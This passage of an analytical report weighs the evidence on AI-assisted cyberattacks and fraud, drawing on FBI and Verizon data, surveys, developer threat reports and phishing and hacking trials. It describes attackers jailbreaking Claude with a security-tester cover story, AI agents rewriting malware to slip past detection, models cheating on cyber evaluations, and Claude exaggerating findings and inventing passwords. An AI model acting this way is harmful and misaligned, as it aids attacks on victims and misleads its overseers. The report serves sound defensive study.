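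The "AI Related" label on these cases depends on what the victims wrote, not on what FBI investigators found. According to Shadow AI Watch, the bureau told *The Register* that it identifies these complaints from victims' statements and the keywords they use. The FBI's statistics pages describe the label as a descriptor for "tracking purposes only", available only after another crime type has been selected. The FBI's number therefore measures perception, much like the surveys of security professionals, but it comes from fraud victims, most of whom know less about the technology.

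Relying on victims' reports can both undercount and overcount AI use. Someone fooled by a good deepfake may never learn that it was one, while a keyword search could pick up a complaint about a fake "AI trading bot" even if the scammer only claimed to use AI. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI thinks the count could be too low, and SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". That is probably right for losses to criminals who used AI. But the figure isn't a floor for the harm AI has added, because some of these victims would have lost the same money to a scam without AI.

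It is unclear even how many of the 2025 investment complaints involved AI. The count ranges from 4,400 to about 62,000, depending on whether one includes only the victims who mentioned AI or everyone who fell for a type of scam that often uses it. The higher figure covers cryptocurrency scams in which criminals win the victim's trust over a long period. Mengesha and colleagues note that the FBI associates this type of scam with AI-generated media. The FBI also reports that criminal organisations in Southeast Asia run most of these scams with the forced labour of trafficked people. Such an operation can defraud people on a huge scale without AI, and if it replaced half of its workers with chatbots, the complaints might look the same.

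The average loss is about $40,000 for AI-labelled complaints and about $21,000 for all complaints. Most of this gap comes from the type of crime, so it doesn't show that AI nearly doubles what fraudsters take. Investment fraud makes up about 20% of AI-labelled complaints but only 7% of all complaints, and its average loss is about $118,500, against $13,000 for everything else. If AI-labelled complaints had only the ordinary average loss for their type of crime, they would still average about $34,000, so the mix of crimes explains about two-thirds of the gap. Some of the rest may exist because people who lost a lot of money write longer complaints, which are more likely to mention AI.

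PPC Land notes that the 2025 report was the first to isolate AI figures, so they show no trend yet. Investment fraud as a whole grew from about 48,000 complaints and $6.57 billion in 2024 to about 73,000 complaints and $8.65 billion in 2025. The $632 million in AI-labelled losses equals about 30% of the increase in losses, so the labelled cases would explain only that share even if none of the money would have been lost without AI. But the complaint data are also consistent with AI being behind all of the growth, if victims recognise only a small fraction of its use.

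Many victims never complain. Mengesha and colleagues cite research, based on surveys from 2005 to 2017, that found only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. That would mean about 20 victims for every complaint, although people who lose their savings probably complain more often than people who lose $50.

Ransomware is also clearly under-reported. The FBI received 3,611 ransomware complaints in 2025, with losses of only $32 million. It warns that the loss figure is artificially low, because it normally leaves out lost business, wages and repairs, and because some organisations report no loss or go directly to a local FBI office. DSIT estimates from its survey that about 9,000 UK businesses were victims of ransomware crime in a year. That estimate is based on only a handful of respondents, but it is more than double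 the number of complaints to the FBI, even though the US economy is several times the size of the UK's.

### An attempt to measure AI-enabled attacks on banks

Mengesha and colleagues tried to find out from public data whether AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms are becoming more harmful. They asked how many financial firms with at least 1,000 employees suffer a data breach each year because of an AI-enabled attack, and compared the 12 months to October 2024 with the 12 months to October 2025. Their method separates the amount of harm from the opportunity for harm, which in this case is the number of attacks:

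change in harm per attack = change in breaches ÷ change in attacks

A rise in breaches could mean that attackers are getting better or worse at breaking in, depending on how much the number of attacks rose. If breaches rise by 40% while attacks double, breaches per attack fall by 30% (1.4 ÷ 2 = 0.7). If attacks rise by only 20%, breaches per attack rise by about 17% (1.4 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.17).

They first looked for breaches in two public databases of AI incidents, which mostly collect news reports. The AI Incident Database had one matching entry for the first year and two for the second. The OECD's monitor, which had listed Bitdefender's survey as an incident, had three for the first year and four for the second. These counts are too small to show a trend, and the entries need checking by hand. In a separate case study of chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues found 77 matching OECD entries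 for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general stories.

They then turned to Verizon's data on finance and insurance, which gave contradictory answers.

| Breaches in Verizon's data | November 2023 to October 2024 | November 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Financial firms with 1,000 or more employees | 117 | 50 |
| Financial firms of unknown size | 648 | 892 |
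| Whole financial sector | 927 | 1,300 |

Breaches at large firms fell by 57% while breaches in the sector as a whole rose by 40%. Mengesha and colleagues attribute the fall to noise and to changes in who sends cases to Verizon. The middle row of the table supports this explanation. Verizon doesn't know the firm's size in about 70% of the sector's breaches, so the trend for large firms depends on a small number of cases where the size is known. If 30% of the breaches at firms of unknown size were at large firms in both years, large firms would have had 311 breaches in the first year and 318 in the second, so there would be no fall.

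Breaches also made up 87% and 96% of large firms' recorded incidents in the two years, compared with 28% and 34% for the sector as a whole. The shares are probably that high because big banks deal with failed attacks themselves and bring in outside investigators only when data may have been stolen, not because nearly every attack succeeds. If so, the failures never reach Verizon, and there is no way to count attacks. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that there are 1,500 to 2,500 financial firms of this size worldwide, but that number doesn't show how often they are attacked.

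Mengesha and colleagues also found no source that separates financial breaches by whether the attacker used AI, so they assumed that AI use is "effectively ubiquitous" in sophisticated attacks on the sector. This is the weakest step in the exercise, because it makes the number of AI-enabled breaches equal to the number of sophisticated breaches, regardless of what attackers do with AI. The assumption also fits the first year badly, since they themselves say there was little concrete evidence of generative AI in attacks until early 2024.

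Mengesha and colleagues concluded that the trend was "unclassifiable". They thought it likely that both the total number of attacks and the use of AI in them had grown, but they couldn't quantify either. This is more useful than a forced estimate because it identifies the missing data. Financial firms have to report many incidents to government authorities, which Mengesha and colleagues suggest may already hold enough information to answer the question.

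Even a successful answer would need careful interpretation. If AI lowers the cost of attacks so much that criminals launch ten times as many and succeed half as often, harm per attack falls by half while total harm rises fivefold. Mengesha and colleagues would classify this as "mitigating", though they warn that total harm can still grow in such cases. A risk assessor interested in uplift would consider the same result a serious increase in risk.

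### The rise in late 2026

The records described so far mostly cover 2024 and 2025. In autumn 2026, official bodies in several countries began to report a change. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that on 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial models.

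Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day. In the spring it had been receiving fewer than 200 a month, or fewer than seven a day. Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports that on 5 December the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns that had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

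Chance can't explain an eightfold jump, and a change in companies' willingness to report probably can't either. The jump could still overstate the rise in separate attacks, because one breach at a shared supplier can lead each of its customers to file a report. In Verizon's latest data, 48% of breaches involved a third party. AI's role is less certain than the jump, because the regulator's count covers all breaches through unauthorised access, and the claim that many of them involved AI is a belief about the cause.

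Still, the timing is hard to dismiss, because agencies in three countries reported more attacks, or new campaigns, within the same few months. The agencies probably share intelligence, so their observations aren't fully independent, but Japan's count of breach reports doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about AI.

The British agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and thought good security practice would stop nearly all of them. This fits better with attackers making more attempts, which Murray and colleagues call volume uplift, than with each attempt achieving much more. Many more attempts can still do a lot of harm, because plenty of organisations don't follow good practice. In the UK survey, only 47% of businesses required two-factor authentication, a second proof of identity besides the password.

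### Whether the surveys saw it first

Security professionals had been reporting a surge in AI-enabled attacks for more than a year by then, but that does not necessarily mean they anticipated it.

| Source | Date | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Team8 | Published July 2025 | One in four security chiefs had experienced an AI-generated attack |
| UK breaches survey | August to December 2025, asking about the previous 12 months | 43% of businesses had a breach or attack, unchanged |
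| Darktrace | October to November 2025 | 87% said AI was significantly increasing the threats needing attention |
| LevelBlue | Published February 2026 | 51% of CIOs thought AI-powered attacks were likely within 12 months |
| SANS | Published July 2026 | 78% of organisations had a confirmed or suspected AI-enabled attack |
| UK, Japanese and US agencies | September to December 2026 | A marked rise in attacks, many of them linked to AI |

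Darktrace's respondents answered about ten months before the rise that the British agency describes. Ipsos interviewed UK businesses in the same weeks as Darktrace's survey and found no increase in the share attacked or in the frequency of attacks.

The respondents may have noticed something missing from the official figures. Security staff see failed attacks, which breach records leave out, and the UK survey mostly covers small firms, which attackers with new tools might not have targeted. Attackers were certainly using AI by then, so a high figure would have been accurate in a survey that asked only whether they were.

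Respondents went further than that when they said that AI was *significantly increasing* the number of threats, and the evidence that they foresaw the later rise is weak. If the surveys were an early warning, their figures should have climbed as the rise approached. But concern about AI-powered phishing fell in the SANS survey in the year before the rise. In O'Reilly's survey in September 2026, when the rise was beginning, the share who had encountered AI-generated phishing was slightly below Bitdefender's figure for a similar question a few months earlier. The two surveys had different samples, and a question about the past year is slow to pick up a change that has just begun. But surveys that give high figures every year will also give a high figure just before a real surge, so that figure is little evidence of foresight.

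The forecast by LevelBlue's CIOs held up somewhat better in this comparison. It had a time limit, and the rise began about seven months later. It wasn't a difficult forecast, since some organisations were already reporting AI-enabled attacks, and nobody has checked whether the 51% who expected an AI-enabled attack were the ones attacked. But unlike the answers to most of the survey questions, the forecast can at least be compared with what happened.

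On the available evidence, the surveys reported a surge before the records showed one. Later records could change this conclusion about 2025 only if they included attacks that nobody reported at the time. They will be a better test of what happened in 2026, but they will take a while to arrive. If Verizon keeps to its timetable, its 2027 report will cover the year to October 2026 and include only the first two months of the rise. UK businesses that Ipsos interviews in August 2026 would be answering before the rise began, and those it interviews in December would be describing a year that was mostly over by then.

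The way cases reach these records may change in the meantime:

recorded cases = actual cases × share detected × share reported

If detection and reporting rates stay the same, a trend in the records reflects a trend in actual cases, even if many cases are missing. If the rates may have changed, a rise from 100 recorded cases to 150 could mean that attacks rose from 1,000 to 1,500, or that there were 1,000 attacks in both years and the share recorded rose from 10% to 15%. That share could rise a lot, because only 40% of affected UK businesses reported their most disruptive breach to anyone outside the organisation.

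Counts of AI-related cases are especially prone to error, since a victim has to suspect AI before mentioning it. The FBI's complaint report for 2026, due in about April 2027, will allow the first comparison of these counts between years. Official warnings about AI will lead more victims to mention it even if criminals' methods haven't changed, so the total number of complaints and the money lost will be a better guide than the number of complaints labelled as AI-related.

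## What AI developers and threat-intelligence teams report

Breach records rarely show which attackers used AI. The companies that run the models are better placed to know, because requests to Claude or ChatGPT go through the developer's servers. The developer can see an attacker's request for a phishing email, the drafts the attacker rejected and sometimes what the attacker did next.

### How an account becomes a published case

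Developers have too many users to read every conversation, so they start with classifiers, software that flags suspicious ones. Google uses classifiers for its Gemini models, builds protections into the models themselves, and disables malicious accounts.

Flagging alone would produce mostly false alarms, because attackers are rare. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, 1,000 of which belong to attackers, and the software catches 80% of the attackers while wrongly flagging one in 1,000 of everyone else. It would flag 800 attackers and about 10,000 innocent users. Someone then has to tell them apart, which can be hard even with the conversations available, because professional security testers ask for many of the same things as criminals.

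In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic, which develops Claude, had banned for malicious cyber activity. Automated systems or Anthropic's investigators had identified the accounts. Anthropic summarised each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the techniques attackers use. It then gave the account a risk score from 0 to 100.

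The score is the sum of how threatening the user seems, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero for any of them makes the total zero. Anthropic chose addition so that someone who builds working malware still gets a high score when there is no known victim. Adding makes sense for deciding whom to investigate, but it also means a high score isn't evidence of harm. Guru and colleagues warn that the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed.

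### What 793 users asked Claude to do

Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), the full version of its annual breach report, contains an earlier analysis of Anthropic's data. Anthropic gave Verizon data on 793 "threat actors" it had taken action against between March 2025 and February 2026. The median actor sought help with about 15 attack techniques, and a few sought help with 40 or 50. Anthropic rated fewer than 1% of the actors (at most seven) as high or critical risk.

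Verizon also checked whether attackers were using AI for unusual techniques. It counted how many known hacking tools or pieces of malware already used each technique that Claude had helped with. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none.

This is some of the best evidence about what attackers could have done without AI. If dozens of existing tools do the same job, many of these users could have found one. But Claude may have saved them days of work, or helped people who could never have got the existing tool to run. The method also can't detect a new technique, because Anthropic classified everything using a catalogue of known ones.

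Phishing made up 44% of the techniques for getting into a victim's systems, and exploiting software flaws made up 32%. The executive summary of Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) says that the share of breaches caused by phishing stayed at 16%. One might expect that share to grow if AI made phishing emails much more effective. Verizon suggests that AI may not be raising phishing's success rate against organisations, though it couldn't measure fraud against individuals.

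That is a reasonable guess, but a share of breaches isn't a success rate. If phishing breaches and all other breaches both double, phishing's share stays the same. Calculating a success rate requires the number of phishing attempts, which breach records don't include.

Guru and colleagues reported a more worrying trend in their slightly larger set of accounts. The share with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Most of this rise must be in medium scores, since Anthropic rated almost nobody as high risk in the data it gave Verizon. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

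They also say that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but a rise in the share of risky accounts doesn't show that. The median number of techniques per account was 16 in both halves of the year, but in the second half users asked for somewhat less help with preparing attacks and somewhat more with working inside networks they had already entered. That change is meaningful unless it results from which accounts Anthropic caught.

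All of this describes the models and attackers of 2025 and early 2026. Verizon warned that its assessment might be out of date by publication, and the data end about six months before the rise in AI-assisted attacks that the British agency describes.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a much more ambitious user, a group that Anthropic identified as Chinese and state-sponsored. In September 2025 the company detected the group using Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

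The attackers broke the work into small tasks that looked harmless on their own, and told Claude they were security professionals testing defences. Claude then did an estimated 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. Anthropic inferred this partly from the pace, which peaked at several operations per second. Anthropic knew that its own model was handling these requests, but a victim couldn't prove AI use from the speed of an attack.

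The attackers mainly gained time. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. At ten minutes per four-hour job, one person could in principle supervise 24 jobs at once. The group mostly used freely available hacking tools, so its advantage came from running them on many targets with few people.

Claude also frequently exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. The attackers had to check its results, which used up some of the time they had saved.

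The "80% to 90%" figure is the share of the work that AI did, not a measure of uplift. Without AI, a well-funded state group could have assigned people to the same targets, and it might have broken into the same handful of organisations more slowly, or into fewer or different ones. For these 30 targets, the uplift in breaches can't be more than the handful that succeeded, and it could be zero. The more important gain may have been that the group's human hackers were free to attack someone else, which Anthropic had no way to observe.

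Anthropic also concluded that less experienced groups could now potentially carry out attacks on this scale. A campaign by a well-resourced group is weak evidence for that, so later cases matter more.

### Cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026. It defines uplift almost exactly as a risk assessor would, and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of attacks. But the case studies describe only what happened with AI, so readers have to guess what would have happened without it, based on what each attacker could already do.

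| Attacker | What Anthropic reports | Likely ability without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected Russian state group | Targeted more than 20 organisations and stole over 300,000 identity records from one of them | High |
| Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters gang | Stole data belonging to about 200 clients of one software provider, with AI agents doing nearly all the work | Fairly high, since the gang was already known for large thefts |
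| Chinese-speaking group that included two students | Targeted about 50 organisations and found more than a dozen possible new software flaws in a month | Moderate, since one student had been an intern at a security company |
| French-speaking political hacker working alone | Broke into at least four websites and, in a separate attack, took about 140,000 records | Probably the lowest |

Anthropic uses cases like these to argue that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". The lone hacker's case supports this best, because one person is unlikely to have done so much so quickly by hand. The Russian group's case supports it least, because states could already run sophisticated attacks. The group's use of AI still matters, because when security software detected its malware, AI agents automatically rewrote the malware until it got through. If that works reliably, defenders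 gain much less from each detection.

Google publishes a similar series that covers misuse of other companies' AI as well as its own. In May 2026 it reported the first zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about) that it believed someone had developed with AI. Criminals had planned to use the exploit on a mass scale, and Google thinks its discovery may have stopped them. Google doesn't believe they used its own AI, Gemini, according to a Fortune report quoted in beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*. If they didn't, Google had no conversation to read and had to judge whether they had used AI much as any other defender would.

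Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published on 16 November 2026, is subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". "Agentic" means the AI carries out steps itself instead of only giving advice. The subtitle fits Anthropic's finding that AI directly executed or coordinated most of the operations in its September report.

OpenAI's cases involve more fraud and propaganda, and its claims about what AI contributed are more modest. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found attackers adding AI to their existing ways of working rather than building new ones around it. A scam network apparently based in Cambodia, for example, wanted to work more efficiently and make fewer errors. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers using ChatGPT to write messages that "might be more engaging" and sound less foreign. OpenAI could see the messages but couldn't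 tell from them whether more people sent money.

TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* covers a later case involving romance fraud, fake investments and fake police officers, all scams that criminals ran long before ChatGPT existed. People may do much of the work even in an operation that uses AI. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a fake Russian research centre whose published material was largely original work by employees who apparently didn't know whom they were working for.

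### What developers can't see

Each developer sees only its own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages, so one company's logs can contain just a harmless-looking part of an operation. Anthropic acknowledged its own limited view when describing its espionage case, but added that the case "likely reflects" how attackers use other leading models, which may be true but can't be confirmed from Claude's logs.

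Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer, leave a bigger gap because their developers usually can't see how they are used. The British agency linked the rise in attacks in autumn 2026 partly to such models, so the attackers responsible may be among the hardest for developers to observe.

In several of Anthropic's cases, attackers used access keys stolen from its paying customers, which made the attackers' activity look like the customers' own. The French-speaking hacker ran a campaign this way for a month.

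All of this makes the number of banned accounts a poor measure of misuse. Suppose 1,000 attackers use a developer's service and the developer catches half of them, so it bans 500. The next year, 400 attackers switch to open models, and the developer improves its detection rate to 80%, so it bans 480 of the remaining 600. The number of bans has hardly changed, even though the developer has become much better at catching attackers and can no longer observe two-fifths of them.

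Developers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones. The 832 accounts in the larger analysis are less hand-picked, but Anthropic still included only those banned accounts for which it had enough detail to classify what they did. Busy users leave more detail, so the typical banned account probably asked about fewer than 16 techniques.

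Nobody publishes a complete count that could correct for this. Mengesha and colleagues found that the AI incident-reporting laws in the EU and California cover only narrow categories of serious harm and don't require authorities to make the reports public. Most misuse reporting is still voluntary. Even a complete set of logs wouldn't show what attackers would have done without AI.

### Marketing or transparency

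AI developers, like the security companies that commission surveys, stand to gain from what they publish. They advertise their model's capability when they report a dangerous attack, and their safeguards when they report stopping it. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), a companion to its November report, warns about autonomous attacks and promotes a Google product that defends against them. In its account of the espionage campaign, Anthropic likewise urges security teams to try using AI for defence.

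Critics therefore dismiss the reports as advertising. The National (2026) quotes an X user who complained about Anthropic's September report that the company "says more stuff that cannot be verified" and that the media repeat it without asking questions.

*AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem*, from the research firm Forrester, defends AI developers' threat reports. It agrees that such a report "is marketing", meant to show that the developer detected the attack and stopped it. But it argues that only the developers can see this activity, and that companies rarely reveal how criminals abuse their products. Security teams that ignore the reports would miss information they can't get anywhere else. Forrester isn't neutral, since it sells advice to security teams and suggests they use the reports as "ammo" to get bigger budgets. Its main argument is still sound, because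 a developer that benefits from publicizing an attack can also be the only source of information about it.

Developers also have motives not to exaggerate. A developer that wants customers to trust its model has little reason to reveal that attackers fooled the model with a cover story, or that the model invented passwords during an attack. Those parts of Anthropic's account are more believable because they are embarrassing. Claims that suit the company, such as that barriers to sophisticated attacks have "dropped substantially", need more outside support.

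Outsiders can check some cases much more thoroughly than others. Anthropic's report on the espionage campaign names no victims and includes no technical traces, such as internet addresses, that other companies could look for in their own records. It also doesn't explain why Anthropic believes the Chinese state was responsible. Verizon's involvement in the study of 793 actors provides only a limited check, because Anthropic itself had classified the activity.

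The September 2026 report is better in this respect. Anthropic published technical traces for several cases and says its identification of the Russian group is consistent with public reporting. It also notes that Microsoft had described the same method of theft and malware delivery in July. Researchers provided a different kind of check on an OpenAI case by saying that a think tank in the case had falsely listed them as affiliated, according to *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

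These checks support the claims that the operations were real. They are much weaker evidence of what AI contributed, because Microsoft can examine malware and a researcher can deny working for a think tank, but neither can read the attacker's conversations with the model. Developers could let independent auditors read conversations from a random sample of banned accounts, under a confidentiality agreement, and report how many of the accounts belonged to real attackers and how much the model helped them.

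### How the logs compare with the surveys

The developers' reports show that particular attackers used AI for particular tasks, which surveys can't establish. SANS respondents ticked six of seven AI-enabled techniques at nearly the same rate, but the developers' logs show much more use for some tasks than for others. Of the 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, 67% used Claude to develop malware and only 6.5% used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network.

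The two sources disagree most about malware. It was the most common specific use in Anthropic's data, but AI-generated malware came last in the SANS survey, at 19%. Anthropic's percentages are shares of banned accounts and SANS's are shares of respondents, but the difference in ranking is still informative. The rankings probably differ partly because security staff often can't recognise malware written with AI's help.

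The rest may come from who uses Claude. Four-fifths of the accounts had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, whose users will naturally ask for programs. A risk assessor who looked only at Anthropic's data might conclude that criminals mostly want AI for writing malware, while one who looked only at OpenAI's fraud cases might conclude that they mostly want it for writing messages.

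## What red-team studies and controlled trials find

AI developers can read an attacker's requests, but they can't see what that person would have done without AI. Researchers can better estimate the difference AI makes by asking volunteers to play the attacker and giving AI to only some of them.

### What each design measures

In a capability test, researchers give a model a set of hacking problems and count how many it solves on its own. No human attacker takes part, so the test doesn't estimate how much the model would help one. That depends on what the attacker could already do. A model that solves every problem adds nothing for a criminal who could solve them with free tools, while a weaker model might add a lot for someone who would otherwise be stuck.

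A red-team study is more realistic, because someone has to choose targets, recover from mistakes and decide when to give up. But if every team has AI, the study can't show what the teams would have achieved without it. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) is based on records of everything that participants in a 24-hour hacking contest typed to an AI assistant. The records show how the participants worked with AI, but not how many extra problems they solved because of it.

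A controlled trial adds the missing comparison:

estimated uplift = average result with AI − average result without AI

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Automation* that 13 of 20 people with AI broke into the internal part of a test network, compared with 3 of 20 in the control group, who worked without AI. About 10 of the 13 successes can therefore be credited to AI.

Without random assignment, even a very large comparison can mislead, because skilled people may end up mostly in the AI group. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on a contest run by the training company Hack The Box, with 120 teams that used AI agents and 958 that didn't. Experienced teams did better with AI, and less-skilled teams did worse. But the teams weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so the weak teams that used it may have differed from other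 weak teams in ways that had nothing to do with AI.

Blinding matters when a person judges the results. A judge who knows which participants had AI may mark their work too generously or too harshly, so in a blinded trial the judge isn't told. Participants usually know whether they have AI, and those in the control group may become discouraged when they learn that others have a chatbot. Blinding matters less in phishing trials, because a computer counts the clicks.

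Even a well-run trial measures only its chosen outcome. A phishing trial that counts clicks on a link doesn't measure how often those clicks would lead to stolen passwords, or how often stolen passwords would lead to losses.

### Capability tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested leading models since November 2023. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models could complete apprentice-level hacking tasks half the time.

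AISI also estimates the length of hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the task length models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Task length grows nearly sixfold in a year at the newer rate, compared with less than threefold at the older one. Later models have exceeded the faster projection.

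The result also depends on which skill a test measures. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, examined the public evidence on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Better exploitation alone can still help criminals, because they can look up many publicly listed flaws that slow organisations haven't fixed.

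Test scores can overstate or understate a model's abilities. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that reaches the answer through a loophole gets credit for a skill it hasn't shown. On the other hand, Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

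Capability tests are more useful as an early warning. AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A test of a new closed model therefore gives defenders a few months' notice of what attackers will be able to do with open models.

### Phishing: cheap messages that work

The best-known phishing trial, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024), tested spear phishing, which is phishing tailored to the recipient. The researchers recruited 101 people, mainly around universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and randomly assigned them to four groups of about 25.

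| Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing email | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written and personalised by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI, then checked and edited by a person | 56% |

The gap between the 54% and 12% click rates combines the effect of AI with the effect of personalisation. Human experts also reached 54%, so AI added no clicks over a skilled attacker. That estimate is very imprecise because each group had only 25 people. The 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly 28 percentage points in the experts' favour to 28 points in AI's favour.

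AI's clearer advantage was its low cost. The researchers took about 34 minutes per person to do the same personalisation by hand for four people, while the automated version cost about four cents per email. For 1,000 targets, that is nearly 570 hours of work against $40. But the experts in the trial saved work by writing one email, about a research project, that suited all 25 recipients. An attacker whose targets have a lot in common would therefore save much less by using AI.

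A much larger study, *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), compared AI-written and human-written emails across roughly 9,000 employees of a large public university. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) say it found that AI matched human writers. Those emails weren't tailored to each recipient, so Czybik and colleagues ran an experiment with personalized emails.

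Czybik and colleagues used a German university's phishing training to test 7,741 employees. Software searched the web for each employee, and AI models wrote a personalised email to most of those it found public information about. The researchers report that AI personalisation raised the click rate to 2.74 times that of generic phishing.

That ratio overstates what AI personalisation achieved. It matches the ratio for all personalised emails, including the more successful ones that a person wrote. It also compares different groups of employees, because those with no public information about them received only generic emails and clicked less often. A fairer comparison is possible because the researchers also sent generic emails to a random group of employees who did have public information.

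| Email | Recipients | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | No public information | 3,106 | 112 | 3.6% |
| Generic | Public information | 547 | 32 | 5.9% |
| Personalised by AI | Public information | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a person | Public information | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

Among employees about whom public information was available, AI personalisation raised the click rate from 5.9% to 10.4%, a factor of about 1.8 (95% interval 1.2 to 2.5). That is a substantial effect, and this experiment is much stronger evidence that AI can help phishers than any survey is.

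How much uplift AI gives an attacker depends on what the attacker would have done without it. A criminal who would have sent generic emails gets more clicks with AI, but one who would have written each email by hand gets fewer clicks per email, since the hand-written emails did more than twice as well. Writing 100 emails by hand took an experienced researcher nearly 12 hours, so getting 330 clicks that way would have taken about 160 hours. The AI emails cost around three cents each.

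An attacker might therefore do better without AI when targeting a firm with 50 employees, but would almost certainly do better with it when targeting 5,000 people. In Murray and colleagues' terms, AI gave attackers volume uplift, but it gave them efficacy uplift only when compared with generic phishing.

Click rates in real attacks could be higher or lower. The university had warned employees that phishing exercises were coming, and the researchers used fairly small models that could run on their own hardware. Both probably reduced clicks. The spam filter let all the emails through by arrangement, which could have increased clicks, although the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it. The human-written generic email also resembled messages from earlier training, so employees may have found it unusually easy to recognise as phishing.

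Some newer studies measure people's impressions of phishing emails instead of testing whether the emails trick them. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 70 people to rate either AI-written or real phishing emails. On a five-point scale of suspiciousness, the AI emails averaged 2.75 and the real ones 4.44. Participants also found the AI emails slightly less suspicious than harmless office emails. But the real phishing came from a collection of reported emails, so a person or filter had already caught each one. The comparison therefore probably overstates the AI emails' advantage over human-written phishing in general.

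In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), Francia, Hansen and colleagues asked 180 working Americans to judge emails that GPT-4o had written using four levels of personal detail. With each extra level, the odds that someone said they would click rose by 28%, so they roughly doubled from the lowest level to the highest. Wrong or vague details made people suspicious. The participants knew all the emails were simulated phishing, and none were written by a human, so the study shows which details are persuasive but not what AI adds.

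### Hacking: from no clear effect to a large one

AISI commissioned the largest of the hacking trials, a randomised trial of 157 people that ran between September 2025 and January 2026. The research organisation RAND, which describes the trial in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, wanted to know how much AI helps attackers with limited skill. Participants worked on problems that included exploiting operating systems and finding software flaws, and half of them had AI tools.

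The difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that participants generally struggled even with AI and almost never solved the harder problems. This is evidence against the idea that anyone with a 2025 chatbot could become a capable hacker, though it doesn't show that AI had no effect.

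The same RAND article reports that this changed quickly. After comparing AI agents with humans, the researchers concluded that the AI available in April 2026, three months after the trial ended, made hacking skills "much more broadly available", even to people without special expertise. This follow-up didn't repeat the randomised trial, so it is stronger evidence of what agents can do than of how much novices gain from them.

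Yu and colleagues found that an AI agent had a large effect in a trial of people with experience of penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. They paired the 40 participants, mainly by experience, and gave the agent to one randomly chosen member of each pair. The agent was Anthropic's Claude Code running a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Each participant had eight hours to attack a copy of the same network.

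| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for weaknesses found | 65.95 | 26.75 |
| Average number of weaknesses found | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| Reached the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Attacked something outside the permitted area | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

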